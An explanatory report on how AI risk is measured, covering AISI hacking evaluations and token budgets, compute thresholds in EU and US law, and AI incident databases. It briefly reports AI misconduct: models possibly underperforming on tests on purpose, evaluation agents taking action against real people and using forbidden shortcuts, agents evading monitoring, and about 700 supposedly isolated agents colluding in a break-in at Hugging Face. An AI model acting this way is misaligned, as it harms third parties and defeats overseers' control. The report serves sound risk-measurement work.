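AISI finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend is 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

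What the steeper trend means over a year is easiest to see in an illustration. If a horizon doubles every 4 months, it goes through a quarter of a doubling per month. A trend 60 per cent steeper goes through 0.4 of a doubling per month, which is one doubling every 2.5 months. Over 12 months:

- doubling every 4 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 2^3 = 8-fold growth
- doubling every 2.5 months: 2^(12 ÷ 2.5) = 2^4.8 ≈ 28-fold growth

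A model line that starts at one hour would reach 8 hours after one year on the first trend and 28 hours on the second. After two years, it would reach 64 hours on the first and about 776 on the second. Applying the 60 per cent directly to AISI's 4.7 months would be wrong, because that estimate covers a longer period and a different set of models.

AISI keeps the cap to make results comparable and to hold success rates below 100%, but the cap is now barely enough to prevent perfect scores. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

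The choice of budget also depends on whose attacks evaluators are worried about. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that small budgets show what people with few resources could do, and large ones what well-funded groups could do. For a single hacking task, though, this difference in resources matters little. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, almost any criminal can afford them, so the larger budget is the better guide to risk and the standard trend understates growth. This budget is a greater expense for evaluators than for attackers, because evaluators must run many tasks several times for every model. Each doubling of the budget also adds about the same number of points, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

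The estimate of 14 hours is much less certain than the finding that budgets matter. When AISI described its set of hacking tasks, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon seems longer than any task the models were tested on. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the others would take. The standard trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test set. An attack that depends on one of those tasks might not get easier when a new model comes out.

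Models must also be failing long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. Going by AISI's comparison of tokens with human time, a budget 20 times as large should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon rose only about sevenfold.

### Where larger budgets make little difference

McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. Where the usual budget varies, the table gives the highest value.

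| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
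| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small because evaluators already allow generous budgets on those benchmarks. AISI found that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance there by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within a small budget. The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each extra solution adds about 8 points.

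AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can see whether a program runs or an exploit works, but it gets no such signal for a medical answer. McFadyen and colleagues ran models on Humanity's Last Exam and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was right. The larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Hacking gives similar feedback at once, while an experiment with living cells may take days to show whether it has worked. Fixed budgets are therefore more likely to hide improvement in hacking than in laboratory biology.

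Other researchers have found limits to the gains from larger budgets, even on tasks where agents can check their work. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents used extra tokens to refine their original strategy but did not find a better one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten leading models levelled off as they worked for longer on a mixed set of tasks.

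These findings seem to conflict with AISI's, which showed hard tasks benefiting most from large budgets, but tasks can be hard in different ways. More tokens help when a long attack consists of many steps the model already knows how to take, but they may do nothing when the task requires an idea the model doesn't have. The results in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) fall between the two. All four of its agent systems kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the one before.

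Testing a model at the largest budget would be wasteful if its score levels off early. AISI is trying to identify the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable place to stop, at least for estimating what an economical attacker would spend.

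### From hacking exercises to simulated networks

Evaluators have worked harder to make benchmarks resemble real attacks in hacking than in any other area. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in conversation, then moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

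These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. The one that needs 30 million tokens, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six.

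How large that advance looks depends on the scoring. Completed attacks rose from zero to three in ten with Mythos Preview, an infinite percentage increase. The average number of steps completed rose by about 40 per cent, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Completed attacks matter to an attacker who needs full control, but that count stays at zero for years and then jumps. The number of steps is more useful for tracking growth because it rises before an attack succeeds.

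The Last Ones was also easier than a well-protected network because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), NCSC tells all organisations to reconsider their risks because of the past year's progress.

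Going from no successes to all successes shows that ability has passed a certain point, but not how far past it. Zero Energy has little left to measure in the Astra models. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures their ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The same advance looks smaller on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. FrontierCyber can therefore still measure improvement, so it is better for tracking the next few models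 than a range that models already complete every time.

Realistic tests carry risks as well as expense. AISI gave agents internet access during one evaluation because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October. Internet access also lets models look up solutions, one of several forbidden shortcuts that The Decoder reports from AISI's tests.

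### Practical gains from better hackers

Higher scores do not necessarily mean people can do more damage. Epoch AI examined this for Mythos Preview by separating skill at finding software flaws from skill at writing exploits for them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval is three to 13 months ahead.

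The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to secure software, so much of the increase may have come from people searching harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, which is already heavily checked, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages there are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

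The unclear gain in finding flaws is weak evidence that risk grew more slowly than the exploit scores. An attacker needs both a flaw and a working exploit. If models could already find plenty of flaws, exploits were the bottleneck, and a jump in the ability to write them would raise the chance of a successful attack almost in proportion. The need for skilled people is a better reason to doubt that risk grew as fast as the scores. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) drew on accounts from early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and concluded that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their work. If so, a novice would gain less than the benchmarks imply, though this limit will loosen if models come to need less direction.

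Risk can grow faster than the best scores when more people gain access to capable models. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's filters. In 2025 these models trailed the best models by six to ten months on AISI's hacking tests, and AISI has since found a shorter lag. If, hypothetically, the best models' ability doubled every four months and the lag shrank from eight months to four over a year, the best models would improve 8-fold. Open-weight models would make 16 months of progress in that year and improve 16-fold. AISI warns that its finding of a shorter lag does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

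### What developers gain from high and low scores

Developers run many of these tests themselves and have a stake in the results. High scores on tests of useful abilities, such as mathematics or programming, attract customers and investors. A developer can try several scaffolds, allow a large budget and publish the best result. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users. For example, developers can run a test as often as they like, and they may train on the test questions.

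A high score on a test of dangerous abilities has drawbacks for the developer. After judging that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk. For business customers, according to Goryachev, the model is off by default until an administrator enables it. A developer that would rather avoid these drawbacks can use a basic scaffold, stop the model after a few million tokens and truthfully report that it failed.

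Scores for useful abilities therefore tend to be too high, and scores for dangerous ones too low. If the bias were constant, the scores would still show accurately how much an ability had grown. But the pressure for a low score is probably strongest when a model is close to a threshold. If developers put less effort into testing dangerous abilities as models approach that threshold, the results will also understate growth when it matters most. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms could have the same effect without any decision by the developer.

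A high hacking score can also be a selling point, because hacking ability is useful to companies that defend their systems. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. OpenAI published its own finding about Astra. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also scores some of its hacking tests generously, counting an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 per cent chance on each independent attempt would pass such an exercise about 72 per cent of the time.

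Outsiders can look for bias by comparing how a developer ran its two kinds of test. If the mathematics results in a launch announcement come from a tuned scaffold and a budget of 50 million tokens, while the hacking results come from a basic scaffold and 2 million, the hacking scores are probably too low. Outsiders can make this comparison only if developers disclose their budgets and scaffolds. AISI says some now do, but not consistently.

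## Training compute as a measure of risk

A developer can get a low hacking score by testing a model half-heartedly, but it can't lower the model's training compute that way, because measuring compute doesn't involve testing the model. Analysts usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

### Counting the operations

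The European Commission (2025) gives two methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes it ran at half that speed:

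370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 operations

The other method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust it takes about four more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22, operations.

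The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Errors of that size matter little when the legal thresholds are powers of ten.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

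The case for compute thresholds comes mainly from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), whose argument relies on scaling laws, regularities researchers have found by training models of many sizes. As compute rises, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, and models that predict better tend to be more capable.

Compute also has practical advantages. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so Erben and colleagues think developers know one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will cross a threshold. Estimating compute doesn't require a finished model or a test of dangerous abilities. A cloud company can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies.

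| Law | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The developer counts as a "frontier developer", with extra duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
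| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same compute and revenue thresholds as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European figure comes from *Article 51* of the EU AI Act. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, set out the American definitions. By the formula above, a model with 500 billion parameters crosses the European threshold after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens and the American ones after about 33 trillion.

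### What the count leaves out

All three laws count operations from later training as well as from the main run, but the count does not reflect how much later training improves the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise a model's ability as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Yet fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 1 per cent more on fine-tuning, the total stays below 10^26, although the model may perform like one that took 4.5 × 10^26 or more.

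Developers have since put more compute into the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues report that these stages used about 20 per cent of the total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even that share is small relative to how much they improved the model's reasoning. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while working on a task, which can greatly improve results in areas such as hacking.

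The gap is wider for small models trained by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The Commission's guidelines count the operations used to generate private training data, but not those used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters per token and generates a trillion of those tokens, that adds 2 × 10^24. The counted total is 5.6 × 10^24, which is below every threshold in the table.

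New York's legislature tried to close this gap. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the amended definition as referring only to a threshold of 10^26 operations for the model itself.

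### Effective compute

More efficient training methods cause the clearest growth error. To include them, analysts use effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × training efficiency

If efficiency triples, a developer can get the same ability with a third as many operations. The example below assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold.

| Year | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
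|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 |

The physical count grows 4-fold a year when effective compute grows 12-fold, so the ratio between the two triples every year. Anyone who worked out in year 0 what ability a given physical count implied would therefore underestimate later models by more each year. Risk does not necessarily grow 12-fold, because prediction errors fall slowly as compute rises, and a small fall may or may not unlock a dangerous ability.

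Bengio and colleagues estimate that physical compute grows about 5-fold a year among the most compute-intensive models. They estimate that efficiency grows 2- to 6-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, would grow 10- to 30-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a figure of about 10-fold, which it calls conservative.

Estimates of efficiency vary much more than estimates of physical compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7-fold progress a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 9-fold for the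 most efficient models, with a range of 3- to 40-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a range of 16- to 60-fold.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI asks how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after some model has already reached it. Later developers can copy methods and learn from the first model's outputs, so this rate should be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. It is also more relevant to a fixed legal threshold, which is meant to cover later developers too.

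The data on efficiency are also poor. Nobody observes efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer it from the improvement in ability that compute does not explain. If their benchmarks are saturated, they will underestimate both the improvement and the efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that better training data may explain most of the gains.

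Multiplying compute by efficiency may be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods helped large models far more than small ones. A standard estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 operations. Progress also came in jumps. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer made up 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as compute keeps growing. It also offers another explanation for the larger gains in large models, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models.

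This objection is strongest for tiny models. A run of 10^16 operations is a billion times smaller than the European threshold, so the finding gives little reason to ignore efficiency near 10^25 or 10^26. But the finding does make it risky to extrapolate from large models to what someone could train on a home computer.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers a better defence of the physical count. It found that compute at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the industry were 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of their combined growth. However, the compute needed for a given ability differed by up to 61-fold between developers. Physical compute may therefore be a poor guide to any one company's model, even if it is a fair guide to the frontier as a whole.

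### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this, because they want to use compute only as a first filter. Koessler and colleagues say that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. The filter can flag some harmless models, since later tests will clear them, but a dangerous model that it misses may never get those tests.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, falls below the European threshold. By DeepSeek's figures, R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Later training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 according to Erben and colleagues, more than nine times as much. Yet R1 scored about 20 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The Commission could still have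 classified R1 as a systemic risk, because Article 51 lets it designate models below the threshold, but it would have had to notice the model by some means other than training compute.

The American threshold has the same weakness. According to Epoch AI, the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If MIRI's rates are right, a developer could have matched it a year later with 1.7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold. At 3-fold progress a year, the developer would have needed 3.3 × 10^25. These figures are extrapolations, but the later model would avoid California's rules at any of these rates.

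Whether the filter works therefore depends on its purpose. Compute works fairly well for regulators who want to examine new abilities when they first appear, because the first model to reach a new level has usually taken a very large training run. Erben and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a fixed threshold misses more models each year if regulators want to find every one that could help with a certain attack.

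The two purposes call for opposite changes to the threshold. Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to 10^26 because the current one catches too many models for the authorities to examine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also pressed for an increase. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold meant to stop catastrophically dangerous models must fall as training becomes more efficient. Raising the threshold would exclude more models like R1, while lowering it would add to the number of models covered, which is already growing fast. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

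Lawmakers have allowed for changes to their compute thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

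### When developers keep the number secret

Training compute is easy to measure only for people with access to the developer's records. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, of the reasoning-model developers they discuss, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Outsiders have to estimate the figure, though regulators can require developers to disclose it.

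Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how researchers estimate a model's training compute. They look for reports of the chips used and the training time, and assume that large runs achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' peak speed. If those details are missing, they may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

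An estimate of training compute based on benchmark scores is not independent evidence of a model's ability. If a developer finds a more efficient method, its model scores higher and researchers infer that it used more compute, which hides the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave such estimates out of studies of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

The margins of error are also wide. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of three either way for Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates and a factor of 31 for its "Speculative" ones, such as the estimate for GPT-4. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25, the interval runs from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds. Independent errors partly cancel out in a trend over many models, so outsiders can still estimate the industry's growth over several years, but they cannot reliably measure the growth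 from one model to the next at a secretive company.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Such a check could expose a false report and would also draw attention to an honest developer with a much more efficient method.

### Where compute overstates risk

Training compute, like a benchmark score, does not measure a model's safeguards or how people use it. If one company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a well-guarded model and another uses 5 × 10^24 to train a model that anyone can download, the first model has 40 times the compute, but the second may pose the greater risk of misuse. If safeguards improved with each new model, compute would also overstate how fast risk grows.

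Some operations add more to a model's compute count than to its ability. For example, developers sometimes merge two separately trained models by combining their parameters. The Commission's guidelines count the compute of both, but Erben and colleagues point out that ability does not rise in proportion. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, European law lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold "exceptionally does not present systemic risks".

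Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models. Some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of people a model reaches, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure that reach. But the number of users is known only after release, so it lacks compute's main advantage of being measurable beforehand.

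## Counting AI incidents

Incident counts are at the opposite end of the chain from training compute, because they record harm that has already happened.

Two public databases supply most of the figures on AI incidents. Human editors run the AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that looks for incidents in the news. Laws add their own definitions of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. It counts both harmful events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

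| Term | Where it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part |
| AI incident | OECD monitor | Events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
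| AI hazard | OECD monitor | Events in which AI could plausibly lead to one of those harms |
| Serious incident | EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Critical safety incident | California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |

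What an incident count can warn about depends partly on which near misses it includes. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Failures that stay inside a test don't normally count either, although they may be the earliest warning of a problem.

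The OECD's hazard category is much broader. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Norway's limits on new data centres as a hazard, along with a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

### From event to entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts with a document that someone submits, such as a news article or court filing. An editor checks that it describes a specific event involving harm or near harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true. If the database already covers the event, the new document joins the existing record, so a later lawsuit or official inquiry doesn't normally add to the count.

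Repeated harm is harder to count. Editors may record an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. A scam campaign with thousands of victims can count as a single incident, though editors may also give a notable part of it a separate record.

The OECD monitor uses language models for most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event receives the most common label among its articles.

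To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a language model checks whether any match the new one. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can add several entries.

Neither total gives more weight to worse incidents. A corrected court filing can qualify for the AI Incident Database, and the OECD monitor has an entry for Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor recovered. Suppose 400 incidents each do $50,000 of damage and one more does $1 billion. The largest incident makes up 98 per cent of the damage but 0.25 per cent of the count.

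### The latest totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. Before 2022 the database recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total. By November 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

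These figures are provisional. The AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents from past years, so its count for the latest year may look low until the editors catch up. The OECD changed how it classifies events in November 2024 and then began relabelling older ones. Until it finishes, a rise in its count after that date may partly reflect the new method.

### More harm, more use or more reporting

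A count combines several quantities that can change separately:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share of events reported × entries per event

The invented examples below all assume that AI use doubles, each event gets one entry, and recorded incidents rise by 60 per cent. That increase is close to the actual rise in the AI Incident Database.

| What happens | Uses | Harmful events per use | Share reported | Recorded incidents | Actual harmful events |
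|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting stays the same | × 2 | × 0.8 | × 1 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 |
| Press attention grows | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | × 1 |
| Editors fall behind | × 2 | × 1.6 | × 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 3.2 |

The count looks the same in all three cases, but harm is flat in the second and more than triples in the third. Atherton and McGregor give reason to take both possibilities seriously. They expect prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and list editors' capacity among the limits on coverage. If incidents increase faster than editors can process them, the database will miss a growing share, just as limited testing capacity can hide the growth of an epidemic.

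The OECD has tried to adjust for press attention by dividing incidents by all AI news events. That share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more coverage. But a wave of stories about AI investment would also lower the share, even if AI were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses shares of coverage more modestly, to track which of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, are gaining or losing attention relative to the others.

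Surveys depend less on the press. In a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but the share that had ten or more fell from 11 to 8 per cent. If we take 1.5, 4, 7.5 and 12 as typical numbers for the survey's four bands, these organisations averaged about 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. This is some evidence against a sharp rise inside companies, but it tells us little about harm to the public, who are the usual victims of deepfake scams.

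### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose people use AI systems 100 million times in one year, with 200 incidents, and 300 million times the next year, with 400 incidents. The rate falls by a third, from 2 incidents per million uses to about 1.3, but total harm doubles if the incidents are equally bad on average. Someone deciding whether to use a product needs the rate, while a government that has to deal with the damage needs the total, which is also closer to the underlying risk.

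Incidents involving automated cars can be divided by miles driven, but general-purpose AI has no such obvious denominator. Suppose incidents involving agents rise from 10 to 100 a year, conversations with AI rise from 100 million to 150 million, and the hours agents work on their own rise from 1 million to 20 million. Incidents per conversation rise almost sevenfold, while incidents per agent-hour fall by half. Agent-hours are the better choice here because an agent that works alone for a day has far more chances to do damage than a chatbot answering one question. Developers have these figures for their own services, but outsiders generally don't. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare the safety of different systems without such figures.

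### Rare disasters and the Texas City refinery

Even a good rate can mislead people about the risk of disaster. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180 others. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that the refineries were safe from major accidents.

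Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents, such as falls. Handrails and protective boots reduce those, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. BP already divided injuries by hours worked, but that didn't make its injury rate a faithful indicator of explosion risk, because explosions had different causes from common accidents.

AI incident counts could mislead in the same way. If banks got better at stopping deepfake scams, the counts might fall, but a model that could help someone make a virus would be just as dangerous.

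Counting only disasters doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1 per cent and doubles each year, reaching 16 per cent in the fifth year. The chance of getting through all five years without one is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.72

If the yearly risk of an incident starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, there is a 72 per cent chance of seeing no incidents in five years, even though the risk rises 16-fold. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. A five-year run without incidents is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under a constant risk as under one that doubles every year, so it is very weak evidence that risk isn't growing.

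A better approach is to count smaller failures that share causes with the disaster. The oil industry now tracks leaks separately from injuries, because a leak can be the first stage of an explosion. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be an agent escaping from a test environment or evading its developer's monitoring. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, beyond those OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

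### One entry for 700 attackers

A count of incidents may capture little of their size, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

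The AI Incident Database records all this as a single incident, number 1604, with 12 reports attached. If 7,000 agents carried out a similar attack next year, that would also be one incident, and the count would show no growth.

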